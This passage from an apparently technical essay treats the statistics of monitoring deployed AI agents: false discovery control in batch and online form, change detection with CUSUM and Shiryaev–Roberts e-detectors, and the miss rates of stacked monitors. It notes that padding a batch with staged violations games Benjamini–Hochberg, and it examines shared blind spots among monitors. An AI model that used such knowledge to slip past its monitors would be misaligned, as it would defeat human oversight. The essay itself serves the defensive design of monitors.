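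Someone can exploit the averaging within a batch by padding it with obvious violations. Suppose 20 acceptable sessions have independent p-values, and the operator applies Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target. The chance of any false report is 10%. Someone then adds 30 staged sessions with blatant misbehaviour and p-values near zero. The smallest p-value among the original 20 sessions is now compared with 31 × 10% / 50, or 6.2%, instead of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false report about those sessions rises to 72%, but the false discovery rate falls to 4% because the batch now also produces 30 true reports.

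This can also happen by accident. A broken script that leaks the same test password in 30 sessions has the same effect on every other alert that day. The operator can keep staged sessions out of the batch, count repeated alerts with one cause as a single test, and give serious accusations their own batch. As described earlier, however, splitting the batch into separate budgets raises the overall false discovery rate when reports are few.

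For small batches of reports, Xu and colleagues offer another safeguard. The operator picks a number in advance, say five. If closed e-BH yields at least five reports, the operator uses them. Otherwise the operator uses e-Holm instead, which limits the chance of any false report. The expected error, measured by whichever standard applies, stays within the original 10%.

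## Limiting the share of false alerts when they arrive one by one

Batch procedures need every p-value before they can flag anything. An operator who wants to suspend an agent as soon as its session ends can't wait for the day's other 9,999 sessions, and a deployment with no end date has no total number of tests to divide by. Rerunning a batch procedure after every session doesn't solve this, because the flags can change. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) points out that e-BH, rerun on the results so far, can flag a session and then unflag it after the operator may already have acted.

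Online testing rules set a significance level for each session as it arrives, using only earlier results. Here each session has one p-value or e-value for the null hypothesis that everything in it is acceptable, and the operator wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%.

### A budget that alarms refill

The simplest online rule, alpha-spending, assigns each session a significance level so that the levels add up to 10% over the endless stream. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 10%, but the levels approach zero and the rule has no way to raise them.

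Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed a way to refill the budget in 2008, called alpha-investing. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, give the formulas. The operator starts with some wealth W(0) and pays a price φ_t to test session *t*, which sets the level:

α_t = φ_t / (1 + φ_t)

The operator stakes part of the remaining wealth on each session, losing the stake if the session raises no alarm and keeping it, plus a reward of α, if it does. Suppose α is 10% and the operator starts with a wealth of 10%, then stakes 1 percentage point of it on the first test, which runs at a level of 0.99%. The wealth falls to 9% without an alarm or rises to 20% with one. An operator who always stakes a tenth of the remaining wealth has 3.5% left after ten sessions without an alarm.

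The reward is justified because each alarm adds one to the denominator of the false share, which allows another α expected false alarms. A false alarm brings the same reward as a true one because the rule cannot distinguish them. Alpha-investing limits the expected number of false alarms divided by one plus the expected number of alarms, which differs slightly from the false discovery rate.

### LORD and SAFFRON

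LORD, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, limits the false discovery rate itself. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it to LORD++, which keeps

(sum of all levels so far) / max(number of alarms so far, 1) ≤ α

The sum of the levels estimates the number of false alarms, and slightly overestimates it because some sessions are bad. To stay within the limit, LORD++ spreads its starting wealth w₀ and every later reward over future sessions according to a fixed schedule γ(1), γ(2), …, whose terms shrink and add up to 1. If τ₁, τ₂, … are the sessions that raised alarms, the level for session *t* is

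α_t = w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + α[γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

where only alarms before session *t* count. The first alarm earns only α − w₀ because the denominator is already 1 before it.

*SAFFRON* (2018) presents an adaptive version of LORD that saves budget when many sessions are bad. It picks a cut-off λ, usually 0.5, and charges nothing for sessions with p-values at or below it. The level is the smaller of λ and

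(1 − λ) × {w₀γ(s₀) + (α − w₀)γ(s₁) + α[γ(s₂) + γ(s₃) + …]}

Here s₀ is one plus the number of earlier sessions with p-values above λ, and s₁, s₂, … are the same count restarted after each alarm. When nearly all sessions are good, about half the p-values are above 0.5. The schedule then advances about half as fast, which roughly cancels the factor of 1 − λ, so SAFFRON gains little.

Both rules do well when there is plenty to find. Robertson and colleagues applied them to 172,328 p-values from a database of mouse genetics. Alpha-spending made 795 discoveries, LORD++ 8,517 and SAFFRON 14,268, compared with 12,907 for the batch Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. (The p-values were dependent, so the guarantees for these rules may not hold there.)

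### A long quiet period

The next table shows LORD++ during a stretch without alarms, with α = 10%, w₀ = 5% and the default schedule from Ramdas and colleagues. The last column gives the power of a monitor whose scores rise by three standard deviations on bad behaviour.

| Session | Level | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 400 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 in 5,500 | 29% |
| 100 | 1 in 51,000 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 560,000 | 5% |
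| 10,000 | 1 in 6.3 million | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 820 million | 0.15% |

The invented deployment reaches session 10,000 at the end of its first day. Getting a conformal p-value as small as that session's level would require 6.3 million calibration sessions, or more than 20 months of traffic. If session 10,000 raised an alarm, the level for the next session would go back up to 1 in 400, but a hundred sessions later it would have fallen again to about 1 in 51,000.

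Some of this loss is unavoidable. With one bad session in 10,000, a fixed threshold must be about 1 in 4.4 million for 90% of this monitor's alarms to be true, and it then catches only 2% of bad sessions. But LORD++ keeps lowering its threshold long after reaching that level. After a long run of good sessions, the rule has used up nearly all its wealth and can hardly detect anything, which Ramdas and colleagues call "alpha-death."

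The opposite problem, called piggybacking, follows a burst of alarms. After 30 alarms in a row, LORD++ tests the next session at about 1.5%, six times its starting level. If the attack that caused the burst then stops, the accumulated wealth can produce a string of false alarms, even though the false discovery rate over the whole period stays within its limit.

### Forgetting old results

Ramdas and colleagues proposed a decaying-memory false discovery rate to deal with both problems. Each time a new session arrives, it multiplies the weight of every past alarm by δ, a number slightly below 1. With δ = 0.99, an alarm from 100 sessions ago counts about a third as much as a new one. When wealth runs low, their method can stop testing until the old alarms have faded and then start afresh.

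Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object that a paused detector misses even the most blatant anomalies, and that nothing guarantees the false discovery rate after a restart. Their version of LORD never pauses. They add a small constant η to the number of alarms in the denominator of the false share, which allows a permanent minimum level of

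αη(1 − δ)

Simulations compared the decaying-memory versions of LORD and SAFFRON with the ordinary ones on streams of 20,000 observations, of which between 0.01% and 90% were anomalies. As anomalies became rare, the power of the ordinary versions fell to zero. The decaying versions still detected a substantial fraction of the anomalies and stayed within the target for the decaying-memory rate, but a larger share of all their alarms was false.

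In the invented deployment, about 96% of the monitor's alarms would be false. With α = 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, the minimum level is 0.1%, which gives about ten false alarms a day. At that level the monitor catches 46% of bad sessions, or about one every two days. The rule still meets its 10% target because the decaying-memory rate is an average at a given moment. At most moments there has been no recent alarm, so the false share is close to zero.

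When bad sessions are this rare, the decaying rule is almost the same as a fixed threshold of 0.1%. Rebjock and colleagues also found that their rules trade false alarms against misses about as well as fixed thresholds do. In their view, the advantage of their rules is that the operator can choose the share of true alarms beforehand. That advantage disappears here, so the operator may as well set a fixed threshold based on how many sessions reviewers can read.

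### When sessions depend on each other

The full guarantee for LORD++ and SAFFRON holds when the p-values of good sessions are independent of all the others. According to *e-GAI* (2025), it also holds under a form of positive dependence. If we know only that each good session's p-value is valid given the earlier alarms, both rules still limit the ratio of the expected number of false alarms to the expected number of alarms. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues summarise, with correlations of 0.5 or −0.5 between tests, LORD++ stayed within its target. SAFFRON exceeded its target when few effects were real, and by more as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000.

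E-values remove the need for such assumptions. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, introduced e-LOND, which sets

α_t = αγ(t)(R + 1)

where R is the number of alarms before session *t*, and raises an alarm when the session's e-value is at least 1/α_t. The proof for e-BH carries over with αγ(t) in place of α/m, so the limit again holds under any dependence. It also covers the highest false share ever reached, so the operator can stop and report at any moment, such as right after the hundredth alarm.

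The drawback of e-LOND is that it recovers slowly from quiet periods. An alarm restarts the schedule in LORD++, but in e-LOND it only increases the multiplier R + 1. With the schedule γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), raising an alarm at session 10,000 requires an e-value of about one billion if there have been no earlier alarms, and about half a billion if there has been one.

The online version of e-BH, by Fischer and colleagues, uses the same evidence more fully by allowing late alarms. After each session, it finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* of the sessions so far satisfy

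eᵢ ≥ 1 / (kαγ(i))

and flags all the sessions that do. With the same schedule and a 10% target, e-LOND requires 20 from the first session and 60 from the second. If their e-values are 15 and 40, it flags neither. Online e-BH flags both after the second session, because with k = 2 the requirements are 10 and 30. It never withdraws an alarm, tolerates any dependence and always finds at least what e-LOND finds. A late alarm can't save a deleted backup, but it can still send the first session to a reviewer.

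| Rule | Input | Dependence it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| LORD++, SAFFRON | p-values | None, or some positive dependence |
| LOND (e-LOND's formula for p-values) | p-values | Positive |
| r-LOND (LOND with stricter levels) | p-values | Any |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | e-values | Any that leaves each e-value valid given earlier alarms |
| e-LOND, online e-BH | e-values | Any |

LOND therefore suits conformal p-values from one calibration set, as long as the sessions themselves are independent. If they aren't, r-LOND can be used instead. It usually divides LOND's level by the same factor as the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, with *t* in place of *m*.

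### Overlapping sessions and late verdicts

So far we have assumed that each session ends before the next begins. If sessions in the invented deployment last an hour on average, about 417 are running at any moment. If a monitor can interrupt a session, its level must be set when the session starts, because the level determines how much evidence triggers the alarm.

*Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) adapts online rules to sessions that overlap. The adapted rules set the level for a new session using only the results of sessions that have already ended, and they allow overlapping sessions to depend on each other in any way. According to Robertson and colleagues, the adapted LORD++ and SAFFRON still limit the ratio of the expected number of false alarms to the expected number of alarms. They often have less power than the original versions, because their levels must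 allow for the unknown results of tests in progress.

Reviewers' verdicts arrive later still, but these rules don't use them. They reward an alarm as soon as its p-value falls below the level, whether or not anyone confirms it. An operator who doesn't want to reward false alarms can withhold each reward until a reviewer confirms the alarm. The levels then never add up to more than LORD++ allows, so the guarantee for independent sessions still holds. But if verdicts arrive a day late, about 10,000 sessions pass before an alarm raises any level.

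If no action is needed until the next morning, the operator can treat each day as one batch in an endless series. Robertson and colleagues describe rules for this that reduce to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when there is only one batch and to LORD++ when every batch has one test. If the tests are independent, the rules limit the false discovery rate within each batch as well as overall, and they have more power than rules that decide one session at a time.

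### Reusing leftover evidence

In March 2026, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, published two improvements to e-LOND that keep its guarantee under any dependence. One extends to endless streams the closure method that improves e-BH in batches. The other, donation e-LOND, passes unused evidence from earlier sessions to the current one. An unflagged session can donate its e-value, up to a maximum of 1, and a flagged session can donate up to 1 of whatever it doesn't need to stay flagged. If W is the sum of these donations, each multiplied by its session's γ, the new level is

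α_t = αγ(t)(R + 1) / (1 − α(R + 1)W)

If α(R + 1)W reaches 1, any e-value is enough for an alarm.

The simulations used streams of 200 tests in which nearby tests were correlated and real effects shifted the observations by three standard deviations. Over 200 trials with a 10% target, both new methods had more power than e-LOND, and the closed version's advantage over donation grew as real effects became more common. But as streams grew to 3,000 tests, the closed version's running time rose from milliseconds to about an hour, while donation's stayed in milliseconds. The closed version's total running time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so it would need about 37 hours to process a day's 10,000 sessions.

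They also searched New York taxi demand records for unusual periods. Donation e-LOND raised 16 alarms within periods that annotators had marked as anomalous, compared with 10 for the closed version and 8 for ordinary e-LOND. The annotations are incomplete, so alarms outside those periods are not necessarily false.

Donation barely helps in a quiet period. Before the first alarm, W can't exceed 1, because each donation is at most 1 and the schedule adds up to at most 1. With a 10% target, the level can rise by at most about 11% (a factor of 1/0.9). At session 10,000, that lowers the required e-value from about 1 billion to no less than about 900 million.

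### Evidence from language models

No published work appears to test LORD, SAFFRON, e-LOND or online e-BH on monitors of language models. The closest work on false discovery rates is by Madras and colleagues, who used batch e-BH in their search for behaviour patterns. They considered online e-BH but saw no gain in power, because their searches had a fixed query budget and the online version still needs its schedule set in advance.

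*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on a language model that repeatedly proposed changes to a classifier. Its method, REUSE, limits the chance of accepting even one change that isn't a real improvement. The method's levels shrink as rounds pass and again after each accepted change, because the model may use what the acceptance revealed about the test data in later proposals. In runs of 200 rounds, none of the changes REUSE accepted were false, compared with up to 20.7% for other methods.

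Lindon, of Netflix, argues in *ERCIM News* that AI agents running their own experiments need online false discovery control because each false finding can influence the next experiment. The article reports no test of this.

Robertson and colleagues recommend simulating an online rule before relying on it. For safety monitors, the operator could replay logged scores from good sessions and insert staged bad ones at a realistic rate. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a month of traffic would contain only about 30 bad sessions, so the operator would need to repeat the simulation many times with different staged sessions to measure power.

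## Watching for change over months of deployment

The methods so far test particular sessions or habits. Over months of deployment, the operator also needs to know whether the system has changed. Suppose the monitor for false completion reports flags 0.05% of sessions, or five a day, and after a model update it flags ten a day. The daily rate reveals the change, but a test of single sessions can miss it because each of the ten may look no worse than the earlier five.

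Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring over time as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" If the operator knows the date of an update, they can answer the second question with a planned comparison of the weeks before and after. But many updates come without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 live model services from 10 providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The study had no record of actual changes to check its detections against, but it counted only shifts of at least 12 standard deviations.

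### Why evidence from day one goes stale

The invented deployment handles about 417 sessions an hour, so the false completion monitor flags 0.208 sessions an hour on average. If flags arrive independently, an hour with *x* flags gives this likelihood ratio for a doubled rate:

L = 2^x × e^(−0.208)

An hour with no flags multiplies the evidence by 0.81, an hour with one flag by 1.62, and an hour with two by 3.25. The expected value of L is 1 while the rate stays at 0.05%, as in a fair bet.

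An e-process multiplies these factors from the first hour. A gambler who starts with $1 typically has about $10⁻²⁰ after 30 quiet days. If the flag rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 24 days just to get back to $1. The e-process therefore reacts more slowly after a longer quiet period.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Two older methods avoid this by starting a new bet every hour. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. E. S. Page later proposed adding up evidence over time, which finds small changes faster. Page's method is now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. The other method is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, or SR. In terms of the hourly factor L, and starting from zero, the two statistics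 are

CUSUM: C_t = max(C_{t−1}, 1) × L_t

SR: S_t = (S_{t−1} + 1) × L_t

In the betting interpretation of SR and CUSUM, a new gambler arrives every hour with $1 and bets that the change starts then. SR is the total money held by all the gamblers, and CUSUM is the amount held by the richest. After three hours with zero, one and two flags, CUSUM is 5.3 and SR is 12.8. A month of losses by earlier gamblers does not reduce the winnings of the gambler who arrives when the rate doubles.

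Both statistics are e-detectors, a class that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, introduced. When nothing has changed, the expected value of an e-detector M at any stopping time τ is at most the expected time itself:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

With SR, one dollar enters the game each hour and every bet is fair, so the expected total can't exceed the number of hours. The average run length follows in one line. If the alarm goes off at time T, when M reaches a threshold *b*, then

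b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T]

With a threshold of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 hours. At the same threshold, SR never raises the alarm later than CUSUM, because SR tracks a sum and CUSUM tracks only the largest term in it. Shin and colleagues so recommend SR when the operator relies on this bound. If the operator instead uses simulation to tune both methods to the same average time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, but Halme and Koivunen find that SR is faster for changes that come late.

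A rule can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in the first hour half the time, and otherwise waits 20,000 hours, averages about 10,000 hours. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors rule this out, because with a threshold of *b*, the chance of a false alarm by hour *t* is at most *t/b*. With a threshold of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 7.2%.

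### How long detection takes

After the flag rate doubles, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.08 an hour. The evidence takes roughly ln(10,000) / 0.08 hours, or 4.8 days, to reach the threshold of 10,000. Doubling the average run length to 20,000 hours adds only about nine hours, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

The operator can shorten the delay far more by counting sessions at a lower threshold. Counting the top 1% of sessions instead of the top 0.05% gives the monitor 20 times as many flags, so it detects a doubling in about six hours. Nobody has to read the extra sessions, because the detector uses only their number. A lower threshold may miss a change that affects only the most extreme scores, so the operator may want to count at both levels and treat the counts as two streams.

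The calculation assumes that the operator knows the original rate and the size of the change. As with bets on a single session, a wrong guess about the size only slows detection, but an error in the original rate can invalidate the guarantee. If the operator assumes a rate of 0.05% and the true rate is 0.06%, the expected value of each hour's factor is 1.04 instead of 1. Using an upper confidence limit for the rate keeps the bets valid but slows detection. To cover several possible sizes, the operator can average e-detectors that each bet on a different size, since the average is also an e-detector.

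Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid specifying either number. At each step, their method estimates from past data how the text or images have changed, scores the next item for signs of that change, and subtracts the average score on a calibration set. They prove the bound on average run length only in the limit of large calibration sets, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments. On three real datasets, detectors that kept updating their estimate of the change found changes faster than detectors that kept it fixed. An operator could use such a detector to look for changes that none of the 20 monitors covers.

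### Twenty detectors at once

Suppose each of the 20 monitors has its own detector with an average run length of 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. If the detectors are independent and their false alarms come at a steady rate, together they raise 20/10,000 of a false alarm per hour on average, which is one every 500 hours, or about 17 a year.

The operator can restore the 10,000 hours by raising every threshold to 200,000. This works however the detectors depend on each other, provided each one remains valid given the data from all of them. At the first alarm, the 20 statistics add up to at least 200,000. Their expected sum is at most 20 times the expected number of hours until that alarm, so the expected number of hours is at least 10,000. In the example with a 0.05% flag rate, the higher threshold adds about 37 hours to the delay.

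An operator who only needs to know that something has changed can raise an alarm when the sum of the 20 statistics reaches 200,000. This keeps the same average run length and reacts sooner when an update affects many monitors at once, because if all 20 statistics rise together, each has to reach only 10,000. But the sum does not identify which monitors' rates have changed. To identify them, the operator has to control errors in the list of monitors they report as changed.

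### Why the usual error rates reach one

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if the average run length is finite, neither the family-wise error rate nor the false discovery rate of such a list can stay below one in the worst case.

If nothing ever changes and the average wait for a false alarm is finite, a false alarm will eventually occur with probability 1. An operator who stops and reports at the first alarm will then report only false changes, so the false share and the probability of at least one false alarm are both 1.

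A longer average run length only postpones this report. Limiting the false discovery rate at each fixed time doesn't help either, because the operator reports when the alarm goes off, and that time depends on the data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 unchanged streams for 400 steps with an older method that holds the rate at 5% at each fixed step. They measured 5.1% at step 100, 5.4% at step 200 and 4.7% at step 400, but when they stopped at the first report, the rate was 91%.

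### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, which they call patience:

error over patience = largest possible value of (error rate when monitoring stops) / (expected time until it stops)

Error over patience is the largest ratio of the error rate to the expected duration of monitoring, taken over every pattern of changes and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. The error rate can be the false discovery rate, the family-wise error rate or the per-family error rate. If error over patience is at most α, the error rate is at most αB for any stopping rule with an expected duration of at most B.

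Suppose the operator accepts a false discovery rate of 0.1 and expects to monitor for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, before reporting. The level is then

α = 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001 per hour

The operator may still stop at the first alarm, at the third or when the budget for investigations runs out, as long as the expected duration stays within 1,000 hours. If the expected duration is 2,000 hours, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and at 10,000 hours it reaches 1 and is no longer informative. The same level α also guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, or 10,000 hours, when nothing changes.

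### Naming the monitors that changed

Under a Bonferroni rule, the operator names every monitor whose e-detector reaches K/α, where K is the number of monitors and α is the level. With 20 monitors and α = 0.0001, this gives the earlier threshold of 200,000. The expected number of wrongly named monitors is at most α times the expected number of hours.

The Benjamini–Hochberg version, e-d-BH, applies the e-BH rule to the e-detectors. To flag one monitor, it requires a value of at least 200,000. To flag two, it requires at least 100,000 from each, and to flag five, at least 40,000 from each. If the three highest values after an update are 130,000, 110,000 and 70,000, Bonferroni flags none of the monitors, while e-d-BH flags all three because each value exceeds 66,667, the threshold for flagging three.

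The proof for e-BH carries over, except that the expected value of an unchanged monitor's e-detector is at most E[τ] instead of 1. Hence

false discovery rate ≤ α × E[τ]

As with averaged e-processes, the monitors may depend on each other, but each e-detector has to be valid for stopping rules that use every monitor's data.

If four monitors have really changed, Bonferroni still guarantees an expected wait of 10,000 hours until the first false name, but e-d-BH guarantees only 2,000, because a false name alongside four true ones is only a fifth of the names. Bonferroni's higher threshold is better when each name leads to a costly investigation or a suspended feature, while e-d-BH is better for finding out how widely an update has altered behaviour.

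### Simulated changes in 100 streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested both rules on 100 independent streams of normally distributed data, with a horizon of 400 steps and an error budget of 5%. In the next table, either 10 or 50 streams shift by half a standard deviation at step 101. The delay is the average number of steps until a method flags 80% of the shifted streams at the same time. All methods use SR statistics.

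| Method | Chance of a false alarm within 400 steps if nothing changes | Delay, 10 changes | Delay, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate detectors, no correction for 100 streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Fixed-time rule of Lee and colleagues | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

When there are 50 changes, e-d-BH detects them in about a third less time than Bonferroni, with both methods set to the same false alarm rate for periods when nothing changes. The separate detectors are faster still, but they almost always raise a false alarm.

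In another experiment, each method stopped at its first report. When 50 streams changed at step 101, e-d-BH flagged 2.1 changed streams on average, about 29 steps after the change. The older fixed-time method, with its level divided by 400 to make it safe at any stopping time, flagged 1.8 and took nearly 40 steps. Bayesian methods, which start from assumed probabilities for when changes occur, did better when those assumptions were right. But when nothing changed, one of them made a false report in 95% of runs.

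These data are artificial and have known distributions. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also tested heavy-tailed and dependent data, where e-d-BH kept its advantage over Bonferroni. They did not test monitors of language models.

### A limit at each fixed time

The fixed-time rule in the table comes from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025). At hour *t*, an unchanged monitor's SR statistic has an expected value of at most *t*, so dividing it by *t* gives an e-value. The rule applies e-BH to these e-values, which limits the false discovery rate at every fixed time.

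With 20 monitors and a 10% target, the threshold for naming a single monitor is 200 × t, where t is the number of hours since deployment. That is 4,800 after a day, 200,000 after 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and about 1.75 million after a year. The rule is therefore more lenient than e-d-BH for the first six weeks and stricter afterwards. Its guarantee suits a review on a date fixed in advance, such as the first of each quarter. It doesn't cover a report at the first alarm, and in the table the chance of a false report by then was 5.9%, slightly above the 5% target.

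Lee and colleagues also let the operator switch monitors off after a detection and add new ones, which the main results of Dandapanthula and Ramdas do not cover. In a simulation with 100 active sensors and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the rule was very cautious, and the actual rate was at most 1.3% at any step. A boosted version raised this to 8.1% and roughly halved the total time that changes went undetected. Its guarantee requires data that are independent over time and positively dependent across sensors, and hourly counts from related monitors may not meet these conditions.

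### Never, or not too often

An operator who can't accept an eventual false alarm can't use a monitor with a finite average run length. The operator can instead divide a single dollar among the gamblers, as within a session, for example giving 1/(t(t + 1)) to the one who starts at hour *t*. This limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, but it leaves gamblers who start late with very little money. Shin and colleagues note that the delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which it occurs.

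The table gives rough delays for the monitor whose flag rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, based on the average growth of the evidence. The first two methods use a threshold of 200 for each monitor, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm on any of the 20 to 10%. The last method uses a threshold of 200,000, which allows one false alarm every 10,000 hours on average.

| When the rate doubles | One bet from day one | New bets hourly, sharing one dollar | New bets hourly, one dollar each (SR) |
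|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 3.5 days | 6.1 days | 6.3 days |
| After 30 days | 27 days | 9.6 days | 6.3 days |
| After a year | 293 days | 12 days | 6.3 days |

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes sense when an alarm has drastic and lasting consequences, such as withdrawing a product. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit for monitors that check whether a mathematical proof of a system's safety still holds after deployment, and also opens new betting accounts as time passes. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of limit to test whether an agent's surroundings still match the model used to verify the agent.

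For the invented deployment, SR with a limit on how often false alarms occur is the better default. A false alarm comes about once a year and takes a few days to investigate, and the detection delay stays the same however long the system has run. The operator has to set aside time for these investigations from the start, since false alarms are certain to happen.

### After an alarm

An alarm means that a rate has probably changed, and the change may be harmless or even welcome. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from 60 days before and after a known model update. Their detector picked up a drop in how often doctors restructured the drafts or cut unnecessary text. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes.

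The operator can respond in four steps:

1. Find the hour at which the richest gambler started, which is a reasonable estimate of when the change began, and compare it with the log of updates to the model, its tools and the monitors.
2. Have reviewers read flagged sessions from before and after that hour.
3. If behaviour has become worse, roll back the update, suspend the affected feature or switch to a fallback system.
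4. Restart the detector from zero, with the old baseline if the alarm was false or the rollback worked, and with a new one if the change is there to stay.

A new baseline also requires new thresholds for judging single sessions because, as Xie points out, the old calibration may no longer hold. Detection rules may not carry over between models either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

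Estimating a flag rate of 0.05% to within about 10% takes 100 flags, or 20 days of traffic. For a 1% rate, one day is enough, which is another reason to count flags at the lower threshold. Until the new baseline is ready, the detector has no guarantee, so reviewers should read a larger random sample. Updating the baseline continuously would avoid this gap, but Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) show in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that a baseline that follows recent behaviour can miss an agent whose behaviour worsens slowly enough.

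How much error a restart adds depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee limits the frequency of false alarms, the only added error comes from the extra hours of monitoring. Ramdas proves that the chance of a false alarm in a run, up to any deadline, is at most the run's expected length up to that deadline, divided by the threshold. The lengths of successive runs add up to the total monitoring time. So if each new baseline is valid, the expected number of false alarms in a year from 20 monitors with a threshold of 200,000 is at most 20 × 8,760 / 200,000, or 0.88, however often the operator restarts them.

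A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is different, because each restart with a fresh 10% limit can add as much as 10 percentage points to the total. After five restarts, the bound on the total is 60%. The operator can keep the total at 10% by allowing 5% for the first run, 2.5% for the second and so on. Each halving adds about nine hours to the delay in the example.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove their limit for a single list of changes and note that handling repeated changes requires counting errors over successive decisions. If the operator reports after an expected 1,000 hours, restarts all 20 detectors and reports again after another expected 1,000 hours, each list has a false discovery rate of at most 10%, so the two rates add up to at most 20%. To keep the sum at 10%, the operator has to plan for 2,000 hours from the start and halve the level to 0.00005 per hour.

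## What stacking monitors does to missed detections

The guarantees so far limit false alarms but not misses. Corrections for multiple tests usually increase misses. In the earlier example, dividing a 1% false-alarm budget among 20 monitors raised each one's miss rate from 25% to 61%.

An operator can try to recover the lost power by stacking several monitors that look for the same behaviour. How much this helps depends on how the operator connects them and on whether they miss the same sessions.

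### Monitors in parallel

Suppose three monitors look for destructive deletions, each misses 20% of them, and any one alarm stops the agent. The stack misses a deletion only if all three monitors miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Without independence, the limit on the stack's miss rate is much weaker. As with Spotify's guardrails, the stack misses a deletion only if all three monitors miss it, so its miss rate is at most the lowest of their individual miss rates. If all three miss the same deletions, the stack misses 20% and two of the monitors add no detections.

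For two monitors with miss rates β₁ and β₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact answer in terms of the correlation ρ between their misses:

P(both miss) = β₁β₂ + ρ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂))

Two monitors that each miss 20% together miss 4% if ρ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1.

With more than two monitors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them miss the same deletion. Suppose every monitor misses the same 10% of deletions, and each independently misses 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall. Three of them together miss 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

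A second monitor also needs a share of the false alarm budget. At its usual share of 0.05%, the deletion monitor misses 61% of deletions. If the operator adds an equally good monitor and gives each 0.025%, each misses 68%. Together they miss 47% if their misses are independent, but 59% if the correlation is 0.56. Above a correlation of about 0.67, the pair misses more than the single monitor did. (Joint calibration reduces this cost if the two also raise the same false alarms.)

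### Monitors in a cascade

In a cascade, a second monitor checks only the sessions that the first one escalates, and an alarm needs both. The cascade therefore misses a bad session if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 5% of bad sessions and the second would miss 10%, the total under independence is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

By the union bound, the total miss rate is at most 15%, whatever the dependence between the stages. It is at least 10%, and it equals 10% when the second stage would also miss everything the first one misses. If the operator measured the 10% only on bad sessions that the first stage had escalated, the total is exactly 14.5% with no assumption about dependence.

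The table compares the two arrangements for two monitors with false alarm rates a₁ and a₂.

| | Parallel: any alarm counts | Cascade: both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Misses if independent | β₁β₂ | β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂ |
| Most misses possible | The smaller of β₁ and β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| False alarms if independent | a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂ | a₁a₂ |
| Most false alarms possible | a₁ + a₂ | The smaller of a₁ and a₂ |

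Shared blind spots increase the misses of a parallel stack but reduce those of a cascade. A cascade always misses at least as many bad sessions as its second stage would alone, so its advantages are fewer false alarms and lower cost. If the first stage escalates 10% of good sessions and its scores average three standard deviations higher on bad sessions, it misses about 4% of the bad sessions. The second stage then reads about 1,000 sessions a day instead of 10,000.

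### Constitutional Classifiers++

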